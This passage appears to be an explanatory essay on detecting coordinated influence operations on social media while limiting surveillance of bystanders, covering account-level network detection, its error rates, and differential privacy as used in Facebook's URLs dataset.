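# Measuring manipulation of the information ecosystem without population surveillance

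## What influence operations are and what data can reveal them

An influence operation is an organised effort to shape what a public believes or does while hiding who is behind it. Governments, political groups, businesses and paid private contractors run them. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, counts at least 135 countries that such operations have targeted in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). Investigators find these operations mostly by looking at what large numbers of accounts post and when, and most of those accounts belong to people who have nothing to do with any operation. Measuring manipulation can therefore turn into surveillance of everyone.

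In a hypothetical influence operation, a client hires a contractor with 200 accounts to convince a city's residents that their tap water is unsafe. For one week, each account posts the claim five times a day, usually with a link to the same website, for a total of 7,000 posts. Anyone can see the text, times, links and account names. The platform can also see from its logs that the 200 accounts connected from eleven phones and that the contractor opened most of the accounts on the same afternoon. It also records which users had the claim on their screens and what they did next. If the contractor used a chatbot to write the posts, the chatbot's owner may have the prompts.

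Nearly everyone in the record of views is a bystander. Bystanders also enter the data earlier, when researchers look for signs of an operation. Researchers can't tell whether 200 accounts posting about tap water are unusual without knowing how people post about it in an ordinary week. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025), a study of whether states coordinate their campaigns on Twitter/X, looked at shared retweets, hashtags and links, very fast retweets and similar wording. To judge what was unusual, it added a control group of organic users who discussed the same topics in the same period. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues, 2022) used 11.3 million tweets from one month of the United Kingdom's 2019 election campaign, posted by nearly 1.2 million accounts, most of which presumably belonged to people who were just discussing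 the election.

### Coordinated, inauthentic, harmful

What the contractor does is usually called coordinated inauthentic behaviour, or CIB. Facebook introduced the term in 2018 and defined it loosely as groups of pages or people working together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. A year later it added that fake accounts had to be central. Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, reserves the term for "particularly sophisticated" deception in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. An earlier version also required that the operators primarily seek to manipulate public debate. Meta has dropped that condition but still describes CIB elsewhere on its site as an effort to manipulate public debate.

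The rule applies whether or not the accounts' claims are true. Meta said in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) that it acts on what accounts do, not on what they say or who runs them. The contractor's 200 accounts would break the rule even if the tap water really were unsafe.

Cinelli and colleagues treat coordination, inauthenticity and harm as three independent properties, though people who use the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" tend to assume all three. Activists who agree on a message and post it together under their own names are coordinated but authentic. One person running a single fake account is inauthentic without coordinating with anyone. Harm also varies independently. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 122 papers, points to hate groups that organise openly,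 and to participants in the Arab Spring who hid their identities from their governments and harmed no one by doing so.

Platforms have had trouble judging such cases. In June 2020 many teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa that they didn't intend to attend, and the rally had many empty seats. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have treated this as coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB), since the teenagers used no fake accounts and did not try to mislead Facebook's users. Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda campaign against Hong Kong's democracy movement, led to takedowns by Google and Twitter. Mannocci and colleagues report that Reddit looked at the same campaign and found the material poor and one-sided, but did not consider it a violation of its rules.

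Better timing data would not have settled these disagreements. In *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook?*, Rogers and Righetti (2025) used software that looks for accounts that repeatedly share the same links within a short interval, typically a few seconds to a minute, and examined 19 networks. One consisted of anonymous Czech pages that all shared content from a source classified as disinformation. Others were media groups circulating news stories. In both cases every member shared more or less everything, and the researchers could tell the networks apart only by looking at who the actors were.

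Most detectors measure coordinated behaviour, meaning unusual similarity in what accounts do, whether or not anyone is deceiving anyone. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) label accounts in the British election data as coordinated but do not say whether they are authentic, because this cannot be established from the data.

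### The dispute over "inauthentic"

In *Attributing coordinated social media manipulation*, Thiele, Milzner and colleagues (2025) argue that Meta's term, "coordinated inauthentic behavior", confuses inauthenticity with the intent to manipulate. On a platform where everyone uses a nickname, a made-up name is no evidence of bad intent. They propose "coordinated social media manipulation" instead, which they define as "the orchestrated activity of multiple accounts to increase content visibility and deceive audiences". *Just the tip of the iceberg?* (Milzner, Thiele and Gong, 2025), a review of 83 studies, uses a slightly different definition that explicitly includes intention. Neither definition covers activists who organise openly or a fake account that acts alone.

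Hurcombe objects to the word because of whom it suits. His 2025 paper *The discursive function of Meta's Newsroom* examines 181 posts that Meta published between 2016 and early 2021.

He argues that the posts keep attention on bad actors from outside. They distract from problems closer to home, such as the Facebook Groups that helped claims of election fraud and opposition to vaccines to spread, and the large audiences that highly partisan users with verified accounts can reach. The vague term has since appeared in the EU's 2022 Code of Practice on Disinformation and an Australian industry code. In 2019, a journalist reported that a network of Facebook pages promoted the American outlet Daily Wire without disclosing the connection. Rogers and Righetti similarly argue that Meta's narrowing definition, which now focuses on "adversarial" actors, leaves such a network alone.

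The criticism of the word seems right, because people object to manipulation, and a false name is only one means to it. But the substitute makes measurement harder because its definition rests on intent. Mannocci and colleagues observe that actions are typically visible, while intent is typically unknown or even deliberately concealed.

### Who holds which records

How much a detector exposes depends on the level of data that goes into it.

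| Level of data | In the tap-water case | Who typically holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Published totals | Posts containing the link, per day and region | Anyone |
| Coded account records | What account 4417 posted and when, with a code in place of the name | Platforms, and researchers to whom they give access |
| Identified persons | The names, phones and payments behind the accounts | Platforms and AI companies, for their own users; governments, on request or through their own agencies |

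Some published totals are much more detailed than others. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) include figures on rule enforcement and widely viewed content. *Analysing Problematic Information Sharing Patterns on Facebook at Scale and over Time* (Snurb, 2024) describes a much more detailed source, the Facebook URL Shares dataset. For links that users shared more than 100 times, the dataset gives monthly exposure and engagement in some 48 countries, by broad age group and gender.

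Replacing account names with codes protects people less than it seems to. If a post is public, anyone can find its author by searching for its text, so coded records are still account-level data.

Researchers mostly work with data that platforms choose to release. In the Weizenbaum Institute's *Are we being manipulated?* (2026), Baoning Gong notes that most studies identifying campaigns rely on datasets from Twitter/X, and that Meta and Reddit provide far less. *Fake accounts on social media, epistemic uncertainty* finds that even the companies do not appear to know the full extent of fake accounts on their services, and that outsiders know even less.

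AI companies hold a newer kind of record, the prompts users send to their assistants. Meta took about a month of Meta AI prompts that a classifier had flagged for possible hacking and sorted them by type of threat. The analysis did not cover propaganda, but a company that can search prompts for malware can presumably also search them for requests for 200 versions of a post about tap water.

### Surveillance and the two meanings of "aggregate"

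Population surveillance means collecting records on people in general, without prior grounds to suspect them, and keeping those records in a form that is linked to persons and can be searched. A program that counts posts containing a link and discards everything else does not qualify, nor does an investigation of eleven phones after a tip-off. The British election dataset comes uncomfortably close, because the researchers gathered it without suspecting anyone, organised it by account and made it available for further research, although nobody set out to watch anyone.

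A platform's ordinary logs can have all four features before anyone starts measuring, so the practical argument is largely about who else may search them, and for what. "Suspicion" also can't just mean suspicion of a crime, because the EU's diplomatic service, EEAS (2026), describes foreign information manipulation as a "mostly non-illegal" pattern of behaviour.

Much of the dispute also depends on what "aggregate" means, because the word covers two different designs. With aggregate input, the detector receives only totals or distributions, never data on individual accounts. In the tap-water case, it might receive the hourly number of posts containing the link. With aggregate output, the platform compares accounts inside its own systems and releases only the result, which might be that about 200 accounts produced most of the posts. A company could say "we share only aggregates" about either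 design, but with aggregate output the platform still processes everyone's records, and the public has to trust it with them.

Aggregate input loses detail. For example, 200 accounts that post 35 times each in a week produce the same weekly total as 7,000 residents who post once each. A distribution of posts per account would distinguish the two cases, at least until the contractor acquires more accounts. That may not be difficult, since Meta acted against roughly 575,000 mostly dormant accounts in Pakistan that it believes someone mass-produced for later use.

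### Four things to measure

"Measuring manipulation" can mean finding out whether it is happening, which accounts do it, who directs it, or what effect it has. Each of these tasks requires different data, and success at one does not guarantee success at another.

Showing that manipulation is happening does not require naming anyone, so if aggregate data is enough for any task, it is probably enough for this one. EEAS detected 540 incidents in 2025, involving 10,500 channels, including websites and social media accounts. It warns that the count reflects where its analysts looked, so it is not an estimate of the worldwide total.

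To remove an operation, a platform has to know which accounts belong to it, so its mistakes affect individual people. Giglietto, Graham and Righetti (2026), in *Navigating Coordination and Inauthentic Behaviour*, stress the risk of false positives and of silencing activists.

Identifying the client is harder still. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, researchers have uncovered coordinated link sharing in support of the German party AfD but could not verify who was behind it. EEAS attributed 29% of its 2025 incidents to Russia and 6% to China. Thiele and colleagues try to infer the client from what is visible. They model a client who weighs the chance and value of success against the consequences of failure, the risk of detection and punishment, and the price of the campaign. In this model, elaborate disguise suggests a client with a lot to lose from exposure. This narrows down the suspects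 but would not prove who paid for the tap-water posts.

Sarhan and Hegelich (2025) warn against confusing manipulation with its effects. Polarisation, for example, may result from manipulation without being a form of it. The research overview *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* describes a 2026 study by Appel of deceptive networks that Meta had identified. The networks reached 37 million US Facebook users in 2020, and three of them accounted for about 80% of that reach. The apparent effect on users' ability to tell true from false disappeared once the analysis accounted for their characteristics before exposure.

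Di Marco and colleagues measured how far content spread, not whether people believed it. Coordinated accounts had limited influence in the British election data. In simulations on the retweet networks of known state-backed campaigns, several operations matched or exceeded the spread achieved by an equal number of centrally placed accounts. Whether any reader changed their mind matters most to a worried public, but finding out requires data on the audience, and more information about people who only read than any other question does.

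### Five positions

Five positions on how to measure manipulation follow from these choices:

- Defenders of account-level detection hold that operations show up only when someone compares individual accounts with one another.
- Advocates of published aggregates want platforms to release only totals, under differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result.
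- Supporters of legal access want regulators to approve researchers who may then use non-public platform data for a stated project, as Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act provides.
- Proponents of volunteer panels would recruit people who agree to record what they see online, and leave everyone else alone.
- Opponents of general monitoring refuse any system that watches the public speech of people whom nobody has grounds to suspect, however well it protects the data afterwards.

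## The case for examining individual accounts

Proponents of account-level detection argue that an influence operation consists of relations between accounts, which totals leave out. Most coordination researchers and platform investigators work on this basis. Each of the contractor's 200 accounts posts about tap water five times a day, as a worried resident might. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) points out that operators can tune each account's activity to escape notice. The accounts' repeated use of the same actions at about the same time is harder to hide, because the operation gets attention that way.

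Older detectors judged accounts one by one, mainly by looking for signs of automation, so they missed accounts that paid staff run by hand. Cinelli and colleagues cite studies that found little or no correlation between automation and coordination, which is one reason researchers started comparing accounts with each other.

### From posts to clusters

Mannocci and colleagues describe the steps that most studies follow. Researchers first choose a set of accounts, often the most active ones or everyone who used certain hashtags. For each account, they list actions such as posts and reposts, with the time and usually the content or the other account involved. Two accounts that do the same thing with the same item, such as sharing the same link, have performed a "co-action". Software connects the two accounts, even if they have never interacted, and gives the connection a weight. It then drops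 weak connections and looks for tightly connected clusters, which a person reviews.

Suppose accounts A, B and C belong to the contractor and account D belongs to a resident. In one day they share three links:

| Account | Article on tap water | Petition on tap water | Storm warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 09:00:00 | 13:00:10 | 18:00:00 |
| B | 09:00:20 | 13:00:30 | – |
| C | 09:00:45 | 13:00:55 | – |
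| D | 11:30:00 | – | 18:00:40 |

If two shares count as a co-action only when they fall within 60 seconds of each other, each pair among A, B and C has two co-actions. A and D have one, the storm warning. Requiring at least two co-actions removes the connection between A and D and leaves A, B and C as a cluster for someone to review.

A plain count gives every link the same weight, even a storm warning that thousands of people may share in the same minute. Many methods therefore discount popular items. In the method of Iannucci and colleagues, an item that *n* accounts shared adds 1/(*n* − 1) to the connection between any two of them. If only these four accounts shared the article and only three of them shared the petition, the article adds 1/3 and the petition adds 1/2. The connection between A and B is then 0.83 before any adjustment for time. If 5,001 accounts shared the storm warning,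 it adds only 1/5,000, or 0.0002, to the connection between A and D.

The method then multiplies each contribution by e^(−βt), where *t* is the time between the two shares and β sets how quickly the weight falls as that time grows. With β at 1 per minute, a contribution keeps 72% of its weight after a gap of 20 seconds and almost none after two and a half hours, the gap between A and D on the article.

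Published totals for this example would show four shares of the article and three of the petition. Counts per minute would show a burst at nine o'clock and another at one. Neither would show that the same three accounts produced both bursts, and this repetition distinguishes A, B and C from three strangers who happened to see an article at the same time.

The weakest step is usually deciding which connections could have arisen by chance. Some researchers test each connection against a null model, a statistical description of how accounts would behave if they were not coordinating. Many others pick a cut-off, which Mannocci and colleagues say typically has little theoretical justification. In the British election study, Cinelli and colleagues kept the top 1% of connections by similarity and treated the accounts at either end as coordinated. A rule like that will label some accounts as coordinated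 in any dataset, even one with no operation in it. The usual clustering algorithms add to the problem because they also put genuine accounts into groups, however weak the resemblance.

### Time windows and layers

The choice of time window can change who gets flagged. In the example, a ten-second window yields no co-actions, so the contractor is not flagged. A one-day window gives A and D two co-actions, so the resident is included in the cluster. The studies in the survey by Mannocci and colleagues use windows from one second to eleven days.

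Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026), in *Setting the clock*, ran one repost detector on 14 known operations with seven time windows, from ten seconds to a day. Short windows gave the purest clusters, but only for fast operations. In the operation from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, and in the one from Ghana and Nigeria, more than 80% of windows contained a cluster made up mostly of operation accounts, even when the windows were short. In the Armenian operation and one of the Venezuelan ones, almost none did. Longer windows picked up slower operations but mixed in more ordinary users who had reposted the same material. Overlapping the windows, so that two reposts on either side of a boundary can still count together, made hardly any difference, possibly because the detector already merged neighbouring windows.

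The right window depends on the operation, so investigators can't know it before they find the operation. Iannucci and colleagues avoid a fixed cut-off by using fading weights, but they still have to choose β. They pick the value that separates the clusters most sharply, which seems reasonable, though the sharpest clusters may not be operations.

Researchers also have to decide which actions to compare. An operation's accounts may never repost the same thing but still use the same hashtags or mention the same politicians. Some methods therefore treat each kind of action as a separate layer of the network. This also makes it harder for an operator to hide coordination. If the contractor's accounts each liked thousands of random posts, those likes could obscure the shared links in a merged network, but separate layers would keep the likes apart from the links.

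Most studies still look at one kind of action at a time, and it isn't clear how much they miss as a result. In tests by Iannucci and colleagues, methods based on shared reposts failed on the Iranian campaigns. Their four-layer version did better overall, but its best clusters tended to be accurate and small, probably because groups that held together in one layer broke up when the others were added. *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* (2025) compared ways of combining layers on a labelled Russian operation and found that the choice of clustering algorithm strongly affected the results. The same behaviour can therefore look coordinated or not depending on the algorithm, which should worry anyone whose account might be flagged.

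### Why video is harder

Co-actions on text platforms are mostly exact matches, such as the same link or hashtag. On TikTok, a user can download a video, crop it, put a caption over it and upload it as a new post. Users can also play their own video beside someone else's, or add a reply after a clip of it, sometimes to disagree. Software therefore can't rely on exact matching to decide whether two such videos are "the same".

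Wohlert, Vega and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordination on Short-Video Platforms*, collected 24,463 TikTok videos from the two weeks before the European Parliament election of June 2024, each with the hashtag of at least one of nine German parties. They built seven layers, one each for identical descriptions, hashtag sequences, links and music, full and partial speech matches, and similar images. To find similar images, they took one frame every three seconds and compared compact fingerprints of the frames, which change little when the picture changes slightly.

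The music layer connected 5,049 accounts through more than 435,000 connections, while the link layer connected 13 accounts through eight connections. TikTok suggests popular sounds to people who are making videos, so shared music is weak evidence of anything. The image layer mistakenly matched some pairs of videos because both contained long stretches of black screen.

The hashtag and description layers revealed more suspicious groups. In one, many account names were "user" and a number. In another, the names were typically a woman's name and a number, and the accounts posted talk-show clips with slanted captions. The same person appeared on several of these accounts, most of which were active only around the election. Repetition was a better clue than timing because similar videos often appeared over a longer period, so a short time window would have missed much of the group.

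This evidence makes a plausible case that some of the accounts were working together, but the error rate is unknown because nobody has a list of which accounts really were. Wohlert and colleagues also describe a TikTok study by Luceri and colleagues. In that study, some measures from other platforms, such as matching hashtag sequences, carried over well, but deciding when two audio transcripts were similar enough was a major difficulty.

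Some of the most useful records were unavailable, though TikTok itself presumably has them all. Its research interface supplied transcripts for only 5,690 of the videos. The interface also doesn't show which user wrote each comment, and it is too slow for collecting reposts in bulk.

### How well the detectors work

For Twitter, researchers do have labels, because the company published data on accounts it had removed and attributed to states. Iannucci and colleagues compared 20 methods on 26 of these operations, each mixed with ordinary accounts that had discussed the same topics. Five of the methods were their own, and the rest included detectors of rapid reposts, similar text, and hashtags, mentions or links that accounts used within five minutes of each other.

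Their four-layer method came first on a measure that rewards large clusters made up mostly of operation accounts, with an average rank of 3.12 across the 26 operations. A much simpler method that looks for synchronised mentions was close behind at 3.38. The simpler method had the better average rank across all six measures, 4.74 against 5.10. Simply counting shared reposts came last in both comparisons.

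Ranking the methods doesn't show whether the best one is any good. Researchers often measure that with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of flagged accounts that belong to the operation) and recall (the share of the operation's accounts that are flagged). A cluster scores 0.39 if it contains 39% of an operation's accounts and 39% of the cluster's accounts belong to the operation. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) report that 0.39 was the best median F1 among the 20 methods. They have since reached 0.62 on reposts with a new method, though they gave it the number of accounts to look for. They also warn that dense clusters turn up almost everywhere, whether or not they match an operation.

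For clustering methods, even 0.39 overstates what an investigator without labels could achieve, because it is the score of whichever cluster best matched the known operation, and the investigator would not know which cluster to pick. In simulations by Iannucci and colleagues, with six coordinated accounts among 46, their method scored 1.00 on nearly everything, so real data are evidently much messier.

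The benchmark is biased toward operators who hid less well, because it contains only operations that Twitter caught. It also includes at most 100 posts from the relevant days for each ordinary account, which may make these accounts easier to tell apart from the operation than they would be in practice.

### What the ordinary accounts are for

Researchers collect data on people who have done nothing suspicious, which can look careless about privacy. A dispute over whether states coordinate their operations with each other shows why they do it. In *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used Twitter's published data and reported intentional, strategic interaction among thirteen states, based on how often one state's accounts interacted with another's. Their case studies were Cuba and Venezuela, and Russia and Iran.

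*Beyond Interaction Patterns* tested the claim against ordinary accounts. For retweets and replies, it gave each account a suspiciousness score, which is the share of the account's interactions that went to the other state, multiplied by those interactions as a fraction of the other state's posts. If an account made 20 retweets, and 10 were of posts by a state that had written 100, the score is 10/20 × 10/100, or 0.05. An account that made 2,000 retweets, 10 of them of the same state's posts, scores only 0.0005. The researchers then checked whether operation accounts scored higher than ordinary ones, and ran similar tests on how alike the accounts' activity was.

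None of the 197 tests gave a significant result. At the level of whole countries, Qatar appeared to have some relationship with Egypt and the United Arab Emirates, but when the researchers compared individual accounts with the controls, the p-values were 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies. Differences at least that large would occur nearly half the time if there were no real difference, and the usual threshold for significance is 0.05.

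This doesn't prove that the states acted separately. Some of the operations were tiny (Bangladesh's had 11 accounts and Qatar's 29), so the tests could easily have missed coordination. The researchers also chose control accounts by hashtag, which can capture too broad or too narrow a conversation. But the earlier claim lost its statistical support because someone examined individual accounts instead of only country totals.

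This is a very strong example for defenders of account-level detection, because the totals suggested a conspiracy and the individual records did not. It is also awkward for them, because protecting people from false accusations took data on about 17 bystanders for every suspect. Summed across countries, the study used about 296,000 control accounts to examine about 17,000 operation accounts.

### Why most flags can be wrong

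Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 500 belong to an operation. A detector flags 90% of the operation's accounts and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, which would be excellent by the standards of the tests above. It correctly flags 450 accounts but wrongly flags about 5,000, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts belong to the operation.

The problem arises because operations are rare on the platform, and it mostly disappears in benchmarks, where they are more common. With one operation account for every 17 ordinary ones, as in the data just described, about 91% of the accounts flagged by the same detector would belong to operations. For even half of its flags to be correct on the platform, the detector could wrongly flag only about one ordinary account in 2,200.

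Defenders reply that a flag only starts an investigation. Nobody has to remove an account because of a flag alone, and platforms have further evidence that outsiders lack. In the tap-water case, the 200 accounts connected from eleven phones, according to the logs. Suppose a check for shared phones confirms 90% of the correct flags and only 0.5% of the false ones. That leaves 405 operation accounts and about 25 others, so 94% of the remaining flags are correct.

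The arithmetic is sound if the second check is independent of the first, but often it won't be. Volunteers who run a campaign's accounts from the same office may post at the same moment and also share phones, so both checks would flag them. Still, a second source of evidence probably improves accuracy more than any refinement of the clustering, which is a good argument for letting platforms do the detecting.

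Reviewers can also save work by judging clusters instead of single accounts. Iannucci and colleagues assume that an analyst would sample a few accounts and label the whole cluster suspicious after repeatedly finding evidence of coordination. In one of their measures, a cluster counts as suspicious if most of its members belong to the operation. This is fine for scoring a detector, but it would be a terrible rule for removing accounts because nearly half of a cluster could be bystanders.

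### Activists and fans

People who act together are also more likely to be falsely flagged, and politically active people often act together. A fan club that agrees to post a hashtag at eight o'clock to make it trend produces much the same record as the contractor does. Mannocci and colleagues also treat public authorities coordinating their messages in an emergency as a harmless case.

The TikTok data contain several examples. One large cluster of accounts supporting a right-wing party formed around the song "L'amour toujours", which is popular with the German right and caused a national scandal that May after a video showed people in a bar shouting racist slogans to it. The accounts showed no clear signs of automation and stayed active after the election, and Wohlert and colleagues suggest that the song may simply have united supporters. A smaller left-wing cluster formed around an anti-Nazi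 track. The hashtag layer also grouped accounts of the party Volt, which was openly running a campaign, and may have connected some parties' supporters with critics who used the same hashtag to attack them.

A person who looks at these clusters can often tell what they are, and Iannucci and colleagues say their method needs an analyst for this purpose. Software hasn't replaced the analyst. When Cinelli and colleagues reviewed the field, attempts to separate authentic from inauthentic coordination had produced only limited results, and some researchers avoided the problem by treating any exceptional coordination as malicious.

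The usual shortcuts aren't much better. Automation scores also flag harmless bots that are openly labeled as bots. Many studies estimate harm by counting how many of the accounts the platform later suspended. If the platform used a similar detector to decide which ones to suspend, this amounts to checking the detector against itself.

The defenders' reply is therefore fairly convincing when a platform does the review, because the platform can check when someone opened the accounts and from which phones. It is much less convincing when an outside researcher has only a list of posts. Activists lose some privacy even when a review clears them, because a stranger has read their posts, and possibly their login records, on the grounds that they campaigned together.

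### What each step needs to know

The method doesn't need the same personal data throughout, and most of it could run without any records leaving the platform.

| Step | Personal data needed | Could it run inside the platform? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose accounts | Activity levels, or who used certain words | Yes |
| Collect actions | What each account did, with which item, and when | Yes, the platform already has the records |
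| Connect and weight | Pairs of accounts that behaved alike | Yes |
| Drop chance connections | The same records for ordinary accounts | Yes |
| Extract clusters | Which accounts belong to which group | Yes, and it could release only the number and size of groups |
| Review | Posts and profiles, perhaps devices and login records | Yes, but outsiders then have to trust the result |

Names are unnecessary until the review. For reposts, links and hashtags, the software only has to detect that two accounts shared the same item, so the platform could replace both accounts and items with codes. Comparing text or video requires more information, but fingerprints like those in the TikTok study can replace at least some of the content.

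The connections, by contrast, are new information about people. A finished network shows which people behave alike, even if they have never had any contact. If the topic is an election, the network comes close to a map of political sympathies, and most of the people on it will have nothing to do with any operation. If the platform released only aggregate output, nobody outside it would see that map. A platform that wanted to limit the harm further could build the network for a particular investigation and delete it afterwards.

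Running everything inside the platform has two drawbacks, even if the platform is honest. The platform can't compare its own accounts with those on other services, where the contractor may be just as active. Mistakes are also hard to find. If Twitter had analyzed cooperation between states internally and published only the conclusion, nobody outside the company could have added ordinary accounts to the analysis and found that they undermined the conclusion.

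Account-level detection also depends on operators continuing to leave this kind of trace. Iannucci and colleagues consider this inevitable because accounts have to coordinate their messages and timing to manipulate anyone. That assumption looks less safe now that AI agents can give each account its own wording and schedule.

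## The case for releasing only aggregate statistics

A network of who behaves like whom is dangerous to keep, and advocates of publishing only aggregates argue that society mostly doesn't need one. People want to know whether a false claim about tap water is spreading, how fast, and in which regions and age groups, but nobody outside the platform needs to know who shared it. On this view, platforms should publish totals and keep individual records to themselves.

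Coded records would not protect the teacher, even without the text of her posts. A neighbour who knows three links she shared, and roughly when, can look for the one account that shared all three and then see everything else that account did. Chin and Klinefelter write in *Differential Privacy as a Response to the Reidentification Threat* that research on re-identification has given some lawyers the impression that data can't be used with strong privacy guarantees. They think this view is too bleak because it overlooks differential privacy.

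Exact totals can reveal what one person shared. Suppose a platform reports that 41 people in a town shared a link and, in another table, that 40 of them were under 80. If the town has only one user aged 80 or older, anyone can subtract the totals and learn that this person shared it. A rule against publishing figures for small groups wouldn't help, because both totals cover dozens of people. Differential privacy makes the subtraction unreliable by adding random noise to every total.

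### What differential privacy promises

Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020), in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*, give the standard definition. A procedure is differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ only in one person's records,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

- D is the data, and D′ is the same data with one person's records added or removed.
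- M is the procedure that turns the data into something publishable, including the noise.
- S is any set of possible results, such as "a published count above 120".
- Pr is probability, which here comes only from the noise.
- ε (epsilon) sets how far the two probabilities may differ. At ε = 0.5, one person's records can make a result at most e^0.5, or 1.65, times as likely. At ε = 3, the factor is 20.
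- δ (delta) is a small allowance for rare cases in which the guarantee is weaker. The simplest methods don't need it and set it to zero.

The inequality has to hold for every possible person and every possible result. Suppose a statistical test for whether the teacher's records are in the data has a false positive rate of 5%. At ε = 0.5, its true positive rate can't exceed about 8%. At ε = 1 the ceiling is about 14%, and at ε = 3 it passes 100%, so it no longer limits the rate.

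The promise covers only what people can learn because her records are in the data. If the totals show that people who share the tap-water link mostly vote for one party, anyone who sees her share it publicly can guess how she votes, even if the platform left her records out. Facts that many people's records reveal also stay visible, because the limit weakens from ε to kε for a group of k people. This affects whether noisy totals can expose an operation.

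### Adding noise to one count

Suppose 120 people in a district shared the link. Adding or removing one person changes this count by at most 1, so the count's sensitivity is 1. The Laplace mechanism, the textbook method, adds random noise to the count. The noise comes from a distribution that peaks at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The distribution's scale is the sensitivity divided by ε. With ε = 0.5, the scale is 1/0.5 = 2, and the likelihood of noise x is proportional to e^(−|x|/2).

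If the platform draws noise of 3.1, it adds this to the true count of 120 and publishes 123.1. Without the teacher, the true count would have been 119, and the platform would have needed noise of 4.1 to publish the same number. A draw of 3.1 is e^(−3.1/2)/e^(−4.1/2) = 1.65 times as likely as a draw of 4.1, which is the most that ε = 0.5 allows. Anyone who reads 123.1 therefore learns very little about whether she shared the link.

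The reader still learns the approximate count, because noise of this scale stays within 6 of zero about 95% of the time. An error of 6 is small for a count of 120 and negligible for a count of 120,000. But if the platform splits the 120 people into seven age groups and three genders, the average cell holds about six people, and the noise can be as large as the count. Differential privacy therefore gives more accurate results, relative to the size of the count, for large, coarse totals than for small, detailed ones.

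### The privacy budget

If the platform answered the same question 100 times with fresh noise, a reader could average the answers. The average would typically be off by about 0.3, so rounding it would usually give the exact count. Under the definition, the epsilons of repeated releases therefore add up, so 100 releases at 0.5 total 50. Kifer and colleagues note that this sum is often a loose upper limit and that better accounting methods exist, but the total still grows.

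Privacy loss adds up across repeated counts, which makes it difficult to monitor manipulation continuously. If the same person can appear in every count, weekly counts at ε = 0.5 can reach a total ε of 26 in a year, and the resulting bound of e^26 is far too large to protect anyone. To keep the year's total at 0.5 under simple addition, each weekly count would need noise of scale 104, nearly as large as the 120 people being counted.

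For this reason people call ε a budget. Once it is used up, the platform has to stop answering questions about that data. Analysing published results uses none of the budget, because no calculation on them can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private data again.

Somebody also has to decide who shares the budget. A single budget for all researchers is safest, because the guarantee holds even if they pool everything they learn, but it runs out quickly. Kifer and colleagues describe an alternative in which each research group gets its own budget and signs a contract not to share results from the system with the others. The protection then depends partly on the groups honoring that contract.

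### One action or everything a person did

The definition above protects everything a person did. In a weaker version, action-level privacy, D and D′ can differ by only one action, such as one share. The teacher could then plausibly deny having shared the tap-water link, but an observer might still be confident about her general habits.

The more active a person is, the less a per-action guarantee protects her. In an example from Kifer and colleagues, ε is 0.001 per action, so someone with 1,000 actions gets protection similar to ε = 1 for the whole person, and someone with 3,000 gets something like ε = 3. Even then, an observer may be able to tell that someone is a very heavy user.

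Few people will object to weaker privacy protection for heavy users that are bots, but some heavy users may be activists, who especially need privacy. A platform can protect them by keeping only, say, 1,000 actions per user and applying its privacy guarantee to all of those. Its totals will then understate what the most active accounts did, which is a drawback when studying manipulation because those accounts may be bots.

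### The Facebook URLs dataset

The main trial of this approach began in April 2018, shortly after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Facebook agreed with academic organisations and foundations to give researchers studying elections access to its data. Social Science One, a new body led by the political scientists Gary King and Nathaniel Persily, would choose the researchers so that Facebook could not.

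*Dear Differential Privacy, Put Up or Shut Up* (Francis, 2020) describes the original plan, which would have given researchers exact weekly counts of the people who viewed, clicked and shared each link, with no noise added. The plan relied on removing names and grouping people to protect privacy. Privacy specialists objected that k-anonymity, the rule that every combination of characteristics must match at least k people, gave no substantive guarantee.

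King and Persily thought that totals per link, together with vetting and audits of the researchers, were enough protection. They disagreed with Facebook's stricter reading of privacy law, but more than a year of discussion convinced them that the company would accept differential privacy and probably nothing less. They called it "a technological solution to a political problem", which seems accurate, because Facebook had just been fined five billion dollars and the academics would not have been liable if their more relaxed reading had failed in court.

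Social Science One announced a small release of the data in September 2019, with about 32 million links and 544 million values but almost nothing on who shared the links or when. The full version followed in February 2020.

| | Plan, July 2018 | First release, September 2019 | Full release, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links included | At least 20 users shared them | About 100 public shares or more | About 100 public shares or more |
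| Time | Weeks | When someone first posted the link | Months |
| Place | States or similar regions | Only the country with the most shares | Countries |
| Users | Age, gender, political leaning | Nothing | Age, gender and, in the US, political leaning |
| Typical noise (standard deviation) | None | 200 | 10 for most actions |

The full release covered about 38 million links from January 2017 to July 2019 and contained more than 10 trillion values, which later updates increased to more than 40 trillion. For each link, it gave the number of users who viewed, clicked, shared, liked or commented. It also counted people who shared a link without clicking on it, which Meta's *Private environment data tables* suggests might help identify organised campaigns. In *Facebook Condor URLs Data Release*, Messing (2020), whose team at Facebook launched the dataset, calls the data on what people saw unprecedented.

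A link entered the dataset if its public shares, plus Laplace noise of scale 5, exceeded 100. A link with 90 public shares therefore had about a 7% chance of being included, and a link with 110 had the same chance of being left out. Facebook tried to strip e-mail addresses and phone numbers from the links. It treated the list of links as public and did not apply differential privacy to it.

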